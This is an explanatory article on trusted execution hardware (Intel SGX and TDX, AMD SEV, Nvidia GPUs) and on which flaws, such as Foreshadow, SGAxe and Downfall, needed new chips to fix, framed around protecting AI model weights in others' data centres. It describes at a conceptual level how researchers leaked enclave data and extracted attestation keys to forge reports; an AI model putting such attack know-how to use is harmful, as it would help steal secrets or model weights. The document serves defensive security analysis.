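# Trusted execution flaws that needed new chips to fix, and what they imply for GPUs that hold AI model weights

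## How trusted execution works and which parts of a chip can be changed after sale

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer designed so that the machine's operating system and operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. The processor enforces this with circuits, firmware and keys that its maker built in. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with some version of the feature, and the large cloud companies rent out servers that use it, usually under the name "confidential computing".

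AI developers can use trusted execution to protect a large language model that runs in someone else's data centre. Most of what a developer wants to protect is in the weights, the hundreds of billions or more of numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. Encrypting the weights on disk and on the network is fairly easy. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the hardware must still calculate with the actual weights to answer a query, because methods of computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for models of this size. The weights are therefore unencrypted while in use, on a machine whose administrator can ordinarily read all of its memory.

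Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one commercial version, in which the AI developer runs its models inside a protected virtual machine that the cloud operator cannot see into. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for running proprietary models on other people's servers, the platform operator runs the physical host, deploys its firmware, launches the virtual machines and manages the network. The design relies on the operator to keep the service running but denies it access to the weights, the keys and the decrypted memory. This is awkward when something breaks, because the operator also installs most of the updates.

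### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and encrypted memory

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can read the memory of every machine it hosts. A TEE lets the hypervisor keep managing a protected virtual machine but stops it from reading that machine's memory. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker that Intel's designers assumed. This attacker may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, may interrupt a protected virtual machine at any moment, and decides which memory pages and how much processor time it gets. Such an attacker can withhold resources from the machine or shut it down, so neither Intel's design nor Nvidia's guarantees availability.

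The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must be sound for the protection to hold. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how developers build TEE software, includes the CPU, the TEE's firmware and the code inside the protected area. The amount of code inside that area depends on the kind of TEE. An enclave protects only part of a program. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, gives the example of a cloud service for medical images. The enclave would hold the code that decrypts and processes the images, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads would stay outside. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing programs can run in it unchanged, but much more code has to be sound.

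Both kinds depend on memory encryption. In Intel's confidential virtual machines, as Cheng and colleagues describe them, data stays in clear text inside the processor package. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data in 64-byte blocks as it leaves for main memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key unique to each virtual machine. The processor generates the key when the virtual machine starts. Software refers to the key by a number and never has access to the key itself. Someone who reads the memory chips directly therefore gets ciphertext.

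The chip also needs access checks to protect against software on the same processor. Intel's memory controller keeps a tag for each 64-byte block that records whether the block belongs to a protected virtual machine, and it returns zeros when software outside the protected mode tries to read a protected block. These checks are separate from encryption, and a chip can have one without the other.

### Measure, sign, verify, release

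A remote developer can't directly see what the operator is running. The operator could claim to have started a TEE but start an ordinary virtual machine instead, or start a real TEE containing a program that copies the weights out. Attestation addresses this by giving a remote party a report, signed with a key held in the chip, that identifies which hardware, firmware and software are running.

In Costan and Devadas's account of Intel's enclaves, untrusted host software first copies the initial code and data into protected memory, and the CPU computes a cryptographic hash of the contents, called a measurement, as they arrive. Once the host marks the enclave as complete, the CPU fixes the hash and stops accepting content this way. The host has seen everything loaded so far, so the initial program cannot contain secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting with a generic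 loader that anyone may inspect and that receives the weights only later.

On Intel's confidential virtual machines, a small enclave written by Intel then checks the measurement report and signs it with an attestation key, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such machines in public clouds. A second key on the platform certifies the attestation key, and a certificate from Intel authenticates the second key. The chain ends at the manufacturer, and trusting it means assuming that only genuine hardware holds the signing keys.

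The developer's key service then verifies the report by following the certificates up to the manufacturer and comparing the hash and firmware versions with the values it expects. If they match, it releases the decryption key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the TEE has already generated a fresh pair of keys and placed the public key in the signed report. The key service encrypts the model's decryption key with that public key, so only the program described in the report can decrypt it. The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

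*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, walks through an example in which a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud obtains the key to an encrypted machine-learning model. The virtual machine gets its signed report and exchanges it for a token from Intel's attestation service. It sends the token to a key broker, which checks the contents against its own policy and then requests the key from a separate key management system. That system applies another policy before releasing the key. The draft states repeatedly that the protections it claims depend on the platform being patched and attested.

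The condition matters because the developer cannot patch the operator's servers and can only withhold the key from a server that lacks the patch. To do that, the developer needs the signed attestation report to show whether the patch is installed. Otherwise it cannot tell which servers to refuse, even if the patch works.

### Four products

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors. SGX protects enclaves. To use it, a programmer has to divide an application into a trusted and an untrusted part.

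AMD announced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey, calls it the first trusted execution environment for virtual machines. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, and AMD strengthened it in two later versions, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP.

Intel's counterpart, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), dates from May 2021, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). It came to servers with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors. In TDX, a software module signed by Intel takes over the sensitive part of the hypervisor's work. TDX reuses SGX's attestation mechanism.

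Nvidia added a confidential computing mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, and its engineers described the design in print in 2023. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the mode cannot work alone because it extends the protection of a TDX or SEV confidential virtual machine to the GPU over an encrypted channel, and it isolates the GPU's own memory without encrypting it.

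### From the driver down to the circuits

Costan and Devadas remark that judging a proposed change to a processor requires knowing whether it can be made in microcode or needs new hardware. The same is true of repairs. The table lists the layers in order, from the easiest to change to those that nobody can change once the chip has left the factory.

| Layer | Who writes it | How a change reaches a machine already sold |
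|---|---|---|
| Driver and host software | Chip vendor, operating-system makers, cloud companies | The operator or the tenant installs it |
| Platform firmware (BIOS) | Server maker, from the chip vendor's code | The operator installs the server maker's package and reboots |
| Security-processor firmware | Chip vendor | It travels in the BIOS package, with a driver or as a separate file |
| Microcode | Chip vendor | The BIOS or the operating system loads it at every start |
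| Boot ROM | Chip vendor | It does not |
| Fuses and root secret | Chip vendor, at manufacture | It does not |
| Circuits | Chip vendor | It does not; the owner needs a newer chip |

The top layer is easy to change, but changing it is often of little use for this purpose. A hypervisor patch doesn't protect against an operator who declines to install it. Software inside the TEE is different because the developer chooses it and its hash can appear in the measurement. This layer also includes some vendor code that is part of the trusted base. Intel's TDX module is ordinary software in reserved memory, and a loader can replace it. Intel signs both. Nvidia ships part of the GPU's signed firmware with the driver, which lets Nvidia update that firmware at runtime, according to Gu and colleagues.

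Platform firmware updates involve more parties. According to a security bulletin that AMD first published in February 2025, AMD prepares new microcode and, for some chips, new SEV firmware, and packages them for server makers. Each server maker then builds a BIOS update for its own models. The operator installs the update and reboots, after which a confidential virtual machine's attestation report can show that the change is in force. No party can do the next one's work, so the tenant depends on all of them.

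The security processor is a small, separate computer on the chip that handles keys. In AMD's SEV server chips, it is an Arm microcontroller that manages the virtual machines' memory keys and signs the attestation report. It runs its own firmware, which AMD offers as separate downloads for each of five server generations, from the EPYC 7001 to the EPYC 9005. The vendor can therefore change how an existing chip handles keys and what its reports contain, within the limits of the hardware.

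Microcode is a layer of updatable instructions inside the CPU, which Intel's engineers use for the more complicated parts of the processor's behaviour. An update can add features as well as correct mistakes. For example, Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* mentions a control register that existing processors gained through an update. Intel notes in its public microcode repository that a power reset clears the update, so something has to load it again at every start. The processor can fetch it from the BIOS storage before executing the first BIOS instruction, which is the method Intel prefers, or the BIOS can load it a little later. The operating system can also load it, either early in its own start or while programs are running. Yu, Petkov and Raj write in the Linux kernel documentation that loading it from the operating system is useful for machines whose maker has stopped supporting them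 and for machines that nobody wants to restart.

The route matters because Intel warns that some components of an update take effect only if the processor loads them early enough, in some cases only from BIOS storage. On more recent processors, the BIOS must also load the update a second time on every logical processor after it configures memory, or SGX may stay unavailable. A cloud operator with a current Linux kernel and an old BIOS may therefore have the new microcode but lack part of the fix.

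Vendors cannot update the layers below microcode. The boot ROM holds the first code that a security processor runs, and this code is fixed in the silicon when the chip is made. On Nvidia's GPUs, the boot ROM checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next. A vendor can replace everything above the ROM, because the ROM accepts any firmware with a valid signature, but no earlier code runs that could replace the ROM itself. The main processor also contains permanent code. AMD's bulletin refers to a microcode loader in the CPU's ROM, so the microcode layer itself depends on code in ROM.

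Fuses are one-time switches that the manufacturer sets in the chip, and some of them encode a root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. According to the Fedora Linux project's documentation, one SGX enclave combines secrets in the CPU's fuses with the identity of Intel's signing key to derive a key known only to that enclave and Intel. Intel needs that key to recognise a machine and give it a certificate. Nvidia likewise burns a unique identity key into each GPU, and one of the GPU's security processors uses it to certify the key that signs attestation reports. A firmware update can change how the chip uses such a secret but can't replace the secret itself.

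The last part is the circuits, which include the engine that encrypts memory and the checks that the memory controller makes on each access. According to AMD's feature list, the EPYC 7001 series encrypts memory with 128-bit keys and has room for 15 of them, which limits how many virtual machines can be encrypted separately. The 7002 series has room for 509 keys. The 8004 and 9004 series have room for 1,006 and use a stronger, 256-bit cipher. Firmware decides how to assign the keys, but the owner of a 7001 server who wants 256-bit keys has to buy another server.

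## What it means to fix a hardware flaw

Fixing a flaw in a chip's circuits does not always require changing them, because new microcode can sometimes keep attackers from exploiting it. For example, the microcode might empty a leaky buffer each time the processor leaves an enclave, so that the buffer still leaks but holds nothing secret by then. Whether such an update has fixed the flaw depends on which guarantee now holds, against which attackers, and on which machines.

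### Five outcomes

Whether a flaw counts as fixed depends on the vendor's threat model, its statement of which attackers and attacks the product should withstand. Under that model, a flaw can have one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Which guarantee holds afterwards | Against whom | On which machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair by update | The original one, with every feature intact | Every attacker in the threat model | Machines already sold, once updated |
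| Repair that removes or slows a feature | The original one, but the owner loses a function or some speed | Every attacker in the threat model | Machines already sold, once updated |
| Partial repair | The original one, with gaps | Only some attackers in the threat model | Machines already sold, once updated |
| Repair only in new silicon | The original one | Every attacker in the threat model | Only chips of a later design |
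| No repair, out of scope | None against this attack | Nobody who can carry it out | None, because the vendor says it never promised this protection |

A patch can fully protect one customer and be useless to another, depending on who the attacker is. The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018) describes the Foreshadow attacks, one of which let a virtual machine read the memory of others on the same hardware. Fixing that variant required both new microcode and hypervisor updates. This protects an ordinary cloud customer from other customers, but it would not protect a confidential virtual machine from a hostile operator, who can leave out the hypervisor update.

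Whether a fix is complete can also depend on the machine's settings. For several SGX flaws, Intel gives a fully patched machine the attestation status "ConfigurationNeeded" if hyper-threading is on. Hyper-threading runs two programs on one core at once, so they share parts of the core that can leak data. The fix is only partial until the owner turns hyper-threading off, which slows the machine. Intel uses the same status when software can still change the processor's voltage, a feature Intel locked in response to the Plundervolt attack.

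Other flaws need changes in the enclave's own code. Intel marks the affected machines "SWHardeningNeeded" but does not supply data showing whether a given enclave contains the changes. The enclave's developer can tell from its measurement.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a public table of flaws and processors, labels each case by what the owner has to install: software, microcode, a BIOS update or some combination. A microcode update gets the same label whether it closes the hole completely, slows the chip or leaves gaps. "Not Affected" covers both processors that never had the flaw and those in which Intel addressed it in hardware. "No Planned Mitigation" means that the flaw exists and Intel does not intend to address it, in some cases because it has discontinued the product. This differs from calling an attack out of scope because Intel accepts that the flaw is real, but the owner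 still has to buy a newer machine.

### When a flaw really needs new silicon

When people say a flaw "needed new silicon", they often mean only that a later chip no longer has it. But an update may have already made the flaw unexploitable before a later chip removed its cause. Intel released microcode against Foreshadow for processors it had already sold. Later processors carry a flag showing that they are not susceptible, and according to Intel's guidance, *L1 Terminal Fault*, they need none of the mitigations. The flag alone does not show that the older processors stayed exploitable.

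A better test is whether an attacker in the threat model can still break the guarantee on an old machine with every update installed. If so, and a newer chip withstands the same attack, the flaw needed a new chip to fix. If no attacker can, updates were enough, whatever the maker changed later. In practice, we can only check whether anyone has published such an attack, so later research may overturn the conclusion that updates were enough.

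A chip maker has good reason to redesign a circuit even after patching it. A workaround that empties a buffer slows the chip each time it runs, and a circuit that does not leak does not need the workaround. The new chip then recovers the speed lost to the patch, which had already restored the old chip's security.

A flaw needs a new chip when microcode cannot fix it, for instance because the circuits lack the check that would stop the attack. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) states more generally that the workarounds in vendors' lists of known errors do not suit complex design errors that require hardware changes. In *RemembERR*, a database of 1,128 distinct errors that Intel and AMD published for their processors between 2008 and 2022, the vendors suggested no workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errors and 28.1% of AMD's. The database covers malfunctions of every kind, so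 these shares are weak evidence about security flaws in particular. Some of the errors persisted across 11 generations, so a newer chip does not always fix them.

### Seven dates

The CERT Coordination Center's guide to vulnerability disclosure treats developing a remedy, telling the public about it and applying it to deployed systems as separate stages. It helps to divide a TEE fix into more stages, because several companies have to act in turn and the developer needs proof that they did.

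The count starts when the flaw is reported to the vendor. The flaw is older than the report, and somebody else may have found it earlier, so any figure counted from the report is a minimum.

The vendor patch is the finished update that the vendor gives its partners. According to an overview by Intel (2023), engineers first triage the report, identify the affected products and choose a mitigation. They test whether it works, whether operating systems still run with it and how much it reduces performance. Fewer than 20 partners then check the design, more than 50 server makers, firmware companies and cloud companies test a beta version, and more than 300 receive the production code. A large cloud company may therefore be testing the update before a small one has heard of the flaw.

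SC Magazine's *How Hardware CVD Supports a Trusted Foundation for Computing* describes the usual practice of disclosing a flaw publicly when its mitigation is released, which gives criminals less opportunity to exploit the flaw before it is repaired. The patch can also come before disclosure. eWeek's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack* quotes Intel as saying that it had released the microcode earlier in 2018, before the disclosure that August.

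The platform firmware date is the day a server maker publishes the BIOS package for a particular model. Some SGX and TDX repairs don't need a new BIOS, as a second table in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows. One group of flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2025 required a new BIOS on several Xeon families before attestation could reflect the repair. The flaws disclosed in February 2026 required only a new TDX module, which a suitable hypervisor can replace while the machine is running. For some SGX repairs, the operator can load microcode from the operating system, shut down all enclaves, have the processor record its new security version and restart the enclaves.

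Attestation enforces a patch once verifiers stop accepting machines without it. Verifiers can tell which machines are patched through TCB recovery, the process that gives patched machines new attestation credentials. TCB recovery can happen later than the patch. In one advisory for its Xeon 6 processors, Intel said it had released microcode and would plan the TCB recovery after public disclosure.

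Even when the recovery is ready, Intel does not enforce it immediately by default. It publishes the new reference data on the day of disclosure, but verifiers receive it that day only if they ask for the "early" version. Those on the standard setting receive it 12 months later. For the flaws Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026, the standard date is February 10, 2027, and until then a standard verifier may accept a server that lacks the repair. Intel's reason for the delay is that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of users whose platforms have not yet received the update.

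If an update is not enough, it also matters when the first fixed chip goes on sale and when the last vulnerable machine leaves service. Intel warns that it may not evaluate processors whose servicing period has ended, so the owner of an old machine may have little information by then.

### Exposure as a sum of intervals

Researchers have long described this kind of delay as a window. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a paper on vulnerability timelines, cites a case study by Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh from 2000 with the title "Windows of vulnerability". For a machine with a TEE, the length of the window is the sum of the intervals between the dates. If an update can repair the flaw, the sum is:

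> exposure by update = patch time + firmware time + rollout time

Patch time runs from the report to the vendor patch. Firmware time runs from the patch to the server maker's BIOS package and is zero if the repair does not need one. Rollout time lasts until the operator has installed the update and put it into effect.

A developer can end the exposure before the update arrives by having its key service reject unpatched machines. This protects only weights that a machine has not yet received, since a hostile operator can keep running a virtual machine that already contains them.

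If only new silicon removes the flaw, the sum is:

> exposure by replacement = redesign time + retirement time

Redesign time runs from the first report of a flaw to the first sale of a chip that fixes it. Retirement time runs from that sale until the owner takes the vulnerable machine out of service.

Both formulas measure time from the date the flaw is reported. Subtracting the time between report and disclosure gives how long a machine remains exploitable after the flaw is public. A fleet remains exposed until its last machine is fixed, because a thief needs only one machine that holds a complete copy of the weights.

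### A fleet of 10,000 machines

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 servers of one processor generation. The numbers here are invented and do not estimate the repair time of any real CPU or GPU. The vendor finishes its patch 4 months after someone reports a flaw, and disclosure follows at 6 months. The servers come from several makers, some of which are slow to publish a BIOS package. A machine-month is one server that stays exploitable for one month.

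| Servers | Patch time | Firmware time | Rollout time | Total exposure | Exposure after disclosure | Machine-months after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 fast | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 7 months | 1 month | 8,000 |
| 1,000 medium | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | 10 months | 4 months | 4,000 |
| 1,000 slow | 4 months | 16 months | 4 months | 24 months | 18 months | 18,000 |

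After disclosure, the average server remains exploitable for 3 months, but the fleet as a whole remains exploitable for 18, until the slowest tenth of servers are fixed. That tenth accounts for 60% of the 30,000 machine-months of exposure. Patching the 8,000 fast servers in a week instead of a month would cut exposure by about 6,000 machine-months. This would serve one of the CERT Coordination Center's goals for vulnerability response, which is to reduce the number of vulnerable products in use as quickly as possible. But a thief who wants the weights could still use a slow server for 18 months.

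Enforcement changes this more than faster patching does. If a developer waited 12 months to enforce the patch, like Intel's standard delay, it would stop sending weights to the slow servers 6 months before their update arrives. Enforcing the patch 4 months after disclosure would shorten the fleet's window to 4 months and the total to 16,000 machine-months, but the developer would lose the use of 1,000 servers for 14 months.

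Now suppose that no update can help. The first fixed chip goes on sale 24 months after the report, and the operator replaces 2,000 servers a year. Redesign time is 24 months and retirement time for the last server is 60, so the fleet's exposure is 84 months, 78 of them after disclosure. Each of the 10,000 servers remains exploitable for the 18 months between disclosure and the new chip, and then for another 30 months on average until it is replaced. That makes 480,000 machine-months, 16 times as many as in the update case. The 78 months would fall to 66 if the vendor released the new chip a year earlier, or to 48 if the operator replaced servers twice as fast.

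The developer's key service could deny keys to the whole vulnerable generation on the day of disclosure, without waiting for the operator to retire the last server. But the operator would have no fixed servers for 18 months, and only 2,000 a year after that. In the meantime, the developer would have to run its model elsewhere or accept the risk.

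## Intel SGX: from Foreshadow to SGAxe

Modern processors start instructions before confirming that the program needs the results and is allowed to see them. Fetching a value from main memory takes far longer than adding two numbers, so a processor that waited for every value and permission check would often sit idle. If the results turn out not to be needed or a permission check fails, the processor discards them and continues as if the instructions had never run. Security researchers call this discarded work transient execution.

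When the processor discards the results of transient instructions, it leaves behind any data they brought into a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program can detect these copies by timing its own memory reads, because a read is much faster when the data is already in the cache.

To learn one secret byte, an attacker prepares an array with 256 slots, one for each possible value, none of them in the cache. Transient instructions read the secret and then access the slot whose number equals it. The processor cancels those instructions, but the slot stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of every slot, and the number of the fastest slot is the value of the byte.

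Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, used this method to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. It failed against SGX enclaves because, when a program outside an enclave tries to read enclave memory, the processor supplies a dummy value with every bit set to one instead of raising an error, and the transient instructions receive that value too. The conference slides for *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) quote the International Business Times describing enclaves in February 2018 as "protected and completely secure". By then, Intel already had the first report of the attack that became Foreshadow, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had sent on January 3.

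### Why the dummy value did not appear

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The processor translates these into physical addresses by looking them up in page tables, which the operating system maintains. Each entry gives the physical location of one page of memory, usually 4 KB, and has a "present" bit that marks whether the entry is valid. SGX leaves the operating system in charge of these tables even for enclave memory. It protects enclaves at the end of the translation, when the processor checks whether the physical address belongs to one. If the program may not use that address, the processor supplies the dummy value.

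Foreshadow makes address translation fail before the processor reaches the SGX check. The attacker marks the enclave's page as absent in its page-table entry, and the processor abandons the translation at once, which Intel calls a terminal fault. But the entry still contains a physical address, and the processor uses it, as Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues explain in *Foreshadow-NG* (2018). While the translation is in progress, the processor is already searching the first-level cache (L1), the one closest to the core. If L1 holds data from that physical address, the processor passes it to the transient instructions before the fault takes effect. Weisse and colleagues suspect that Intel made the translation and the cache search run in parallel for speed.

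Memory encryption did not stop the attack, because the processor decrypts enclave data before placing it in L1. The attack works only on data in L1, but an attacker who controls the operating system can put it there. SGX has little protected memory, so it lets the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out and back in. The instruction that brings a page back leaves the whole page decrypted in L1. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues report in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019) that this let them read an enclave's memory while the enclave was not running.

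Enclave developers could not prevent Foreshadow by writing more careful code. SGX's threat model excludes side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing, and developers were expected to write code that leaked little through them. Earlier attacks on SGX had relied on some weakness in the enclave's code, but Foreshadow does not. It also contradicts Intel's documentation, which stated that software outside an enclave could not read the enclave's memory at any privilege level. The basic version does not need administrator rights, so the attacker could be another customer on the same machine.

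### Forging Intel's signature

Intel implements some of SGX's functions in its own enclaves. The launch enclave controls which other enclaves may start, and the quoting enclave signs attestation reports. Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract complete cryptographic keys from both. To confirm that the keys were correct, they started unauthorised enclaves in production mode and forged local and remote attestation responses. Intel's attestation service accepted the forgeries.

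The quoting enclave keeps its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor derives from a secret in its fuses. Researchers used Foreshadow to read the sealing key from the enclave's memory and decrypt the attestation key, which let them sign any measurement they liked. A program in ordinary memory could then pass as a genuine enclave, and a key service of the kind that guards model weights would have sent it the decryption key. The same method let the researchers alter an enclave's stored data without the enclave detecting the change.

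A single stolen key could do damage well beyond one machine because Intel's signature scheme, designed to protect SGX users' privacy, let a chip sign on behalf of a large group without revealing which member it was. Until Intel revoked the key, verifiers could not tell a report forged with it from a genuine one. The extracted keys affected millions of devices, according to the original paper.

Intel's engineers traced the problem to the L1 lookup and found that it affected more than SGX. Besides the attack between virtual machines, they identified a variant that let an ordinary program read kernel memory. Weisse and colleagues confirmed this variant on a Core i7-6820HQ laptop processor. They could read L1 data through a page marked absent, or one with any of 11 reserved bits set in its page table entry. Having several ways to trigger the fault made it hard to block at the source.

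### The repair of Foreshadow, layer by layer

Operating systems can help protect against the variant that reads kernel memory by making sure that page-table entries for absent pages never point to anything secret. This doesn't protect SGX, because there the operating system may be the attacker and can write anything into the page tables. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded in their slides that software alone could not fix the flaw in SGX.

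Microcode could help because it controls what happens when the processor enters or leaves an enclave. Intel's update makes the processor clear L1 during these transitions. According to Intel, this protects SGX without changes to the operating system or hypervisor. The update also raises the security version in attestation reports and gives the machine new sealing and attestation keys.

Hyper-threading leaves a gap because it lets two programs share a core's L1 cache, which the processor clears only when the enclave stops. Until then, an attacker on the core's other thread can read the data the enclave is using. Intel therefore considers the repair of SGX complete only if hyper-threading is off or absent, which a verifier can check in the attestation report. As a further safeguard, an enclave that encrypted its stored secrets with hyper-threading off cannot decrypt them after someone turns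 hyper-threading on.

As far as anyone knew in 2018, a microcode update preserved SGX's security guarantee against Foreshadow on older machines if the owner also disabled hyper-threading. Van Bulck and colleagues were still examining the patches and had found no vulnerabilities in them. An owner who wanted both security and hyper-threading needed a new chip.

### A circuit fix in a server chip without SGX

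Foreshadow affected all the Core processors with SGX that were on sale when researchers reported it, which Van Bulck and colleagues list as the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. Intel's low-power Atom chips with SGX did not have the flaw.

In March 2018, Intel announced circuit changes to protect against Meltdown, starting with its Cascade Lake server processors. When Foreshadow became public on August 14, Intel said the same changes would address it, both in Cascade Lake and in new desktop and laptop chips due later that year. Intel did not publish the circuit design. In their 2019 article, Van Bulck and colleagues write that they could only guess at the underlying flaw because so little about the processors was public.

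Cascade Lake went on sale in April 2019, but it did not help SGX users because these Xeon Scalable processors did not support SGX. SGX was available on desktop and laptop chips and on small Xeon servers with one processor, but it reached the Xeon Scalable line only with the Ice Lake generation in April 2021.

The first SGX chips with the new circuit were desktop processors of the Coffee Lake Refresh generation, which Intel began selling in October 2018. Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin used one of them, the Core i9-9900K, for their experiments in *SGAxe*, and they describe the generation as having hardware mitigations against Meltdown and Foreshadow. Intel considered hyper-threading safe on these chips. For large servers, the hardware fix dates from April 2021, although their owners had not had a vulnerable version of SGX to replace.

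The first SGX chip with the new circuit went on sale nine months after Foreshadow was first reported. A redesign probably takes longer than that. Intel had a head start of about half a year because it had known about Meltdown since mid-2017 and was already changing the circuits concerned. It also helped that the rules of SGX did not have to change. Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in enclaves, quotes the original paper as saying that Foreshadow exploits an implementation bug and does not undermine SGX's architectural design.

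### CacheOut and SGAxe

After L1 was closed off, other places where a core keeps data were still open to attack. One of these is the line fill buffer, which holds data on its way between L1 and the larger caches. In 2019, researchers published a group of attacks on such buffers that Intel calls microarchitectural data sampling. Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues say in their slides for *CacheOut and SGAxe* that leaking data from the caches was no longer possible after 2018, but that there turned out to be more buffers.

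Intel repaired older chips much as it had for Foreshadow, with new microcode that let the processor overwrite the buffers whenever it switched between programs that should not see each other's data. Newer chips had hardware changes.

CacheOut gets around the overwriting by putting data back into the fill buffer afterwards. L1 holds only 32 KB on these processors, so new data displaces old data. If a program has modified the old data, the processor must write it back to the larger caches, and it can pass through the fill buffer on the way. An attacker can therefore push a secret into the buffer by filling L1 with other data. The attacker can also choose which part of L1 to push out, whereas the 2019 attacks gave little control over what leaked.

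CacheOut reads the buffer using TSX, a processor feature that groups memory operations so that they all take effect or none do. When such a group fails partway through, transient instructions can pick up stale data from the buffer. Intel had issued a fix for that leak in November 2019, but it was insufficient. Operating systems on newer machines also left TSX off by default, but an attacker who controls the operating system can turn it back on. Intel's microcode made TSX operations fail while SGX was active, so Intel considered the combination safe.

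SGAxe applies CacheOut to Intel's quoting enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues ran the experiment on a Core i9-9900K, which has the hardware fix for Foreshadow, with the latest microcode and quoting enclave. They enabled the mitigation for Plundervolt and added a separate graphics card, because Intel considered the built-in one unsafe for SGX. Before starting, they asked Intel's attestation server to assess the machine, and it returned "Enclave TRUSTED".

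The quoting enclave now erased its sealing key immediately after use, which left little time to read it. The researchers used the operating system's control over memory pages to halt the enclave while the key was still in memory. They never let it resume, so no defence in the enclave's own code could run. They then repeatedly moved the page holding the key in and out of protected memory, which kept passing a decrypted copy through L1, and collected the leaked bytes.

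The cipher expands its key into 176 bytes of round keys. Over five runs, the researchers recovered an average of 148.6 of these bytes correctly, about 84%, but did not know which ones were wrong. Because each byte of a round key depends on two earlier bytes, they could detect errors by checking the candidate values against one another, and they found the sealing key within seconds on an ordinary laptop. They used it to decrypt the attestation key and built a fake quoting enclave that would sign any report without checking it.

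SGAxe thus extracted the same key as Foreshadow, on a chip that Intel had redesigned to stop Foreshadow. The redesign stopped the L1 lookup from leaking the data, but the data leaked through the fill buffer instead.

### 134 days without an update

The researchers told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019, and the first results on SGX became public by agreement on January 27, 2020, before Intel had a countermeasure ready. Intel released its microcode update on June 9, the day SGAxe was published, so SGX owners went 134 days without an update for a publicly known flaw. During that time, even fully patched machines were vulnerable, so a key service that trusted Intel's attestation could have protected itself only by refusing every affected processor generation.

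The update then fixed the flaw on chips already sold. According to Intel's list, CacheOut affected SGX processors from Skylake to Coffee Lake Refresh but not Ice Lake, the next core design. Ice Lake laptops with SGX went on sale in 2019, shortly before the researchers reported the flaw to Intel. So nobody had to wait for a redesign, and Intel can't have changed the design in response to that report.

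The Hacker News (2020) reported CrossTalk alongside SGAxe. This attack, from researchers at VU Amsterdam, let code on one core obtain private keys from an enclave on another. Turning off hyper-threading stops untrusted code from sharing a core with an enclave, so it did not protect against an attack from a different core.

### ÆPIC Leak and Downfall

In August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Ice Lake chips that Skylake and Coffee Lake chips did not have. Software can read the registers of the processor's interrupt controller as if they were ordinary memory, but some addresses in that region have no register behind them. On Ice Lake, reading those addresses could return stale data that had recently passed between the caches, including data from enclaves. The processor returned the data as the result of a normal read, so the attacker needed neither transient execution nor timing.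 Reading the region requires administrator rights, which SGX's threat model assumes the attacker has. The researchers used the flaw to extract attestation keys, and Intel responded with microcode and new SGX software.

Downfall, which Daniel Moghimi of Google disclosed in August 2023, again used transient execution. It exploits the "gather" instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory. While executing it, the processor could pass stale data from an internal buffer to transient instructions, including data from another program or an enclave. The flaw affected Skylake through Ice Lake, and so nearly every SGX processor on the market since 2015, including those with the circuit fixes for Foreshadow. Intel released a microcode update that stops gather from passing on data in this way, but said the update could slow some workloads by up to 50%.

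| Attack | Report to Intel | Public disclosure | Repair for chips already sold | SGX chips with the flaw | First SGX chips free of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | January 2018 | August 2018 | Microcode in 2018, complete only with hyper-threading off | Core chips from Skylake until the redesign | Coffee Lake Refresh, October 2018 |
| CacheOut and SGAxe | October 2019 | January and June 2020 | Microcode, June 2020 | Skylake to Coffee Lake Refresh | Ice Lake laptops, 2019 |
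| ÆPIC Leak | December 2021 | August 2022 | Microcode and SGX software, August 2022 | Ice Lake | Skylake, 2015, and the other generations before Ice Lake |
| Downfall | August 2022 | August 2023 | Microcode, August 2023, at some cost in speed | Skylake to Ice Lake | Sapphire Rapids servers, January 2023 |

### Did each generation cure the last one's flaw?

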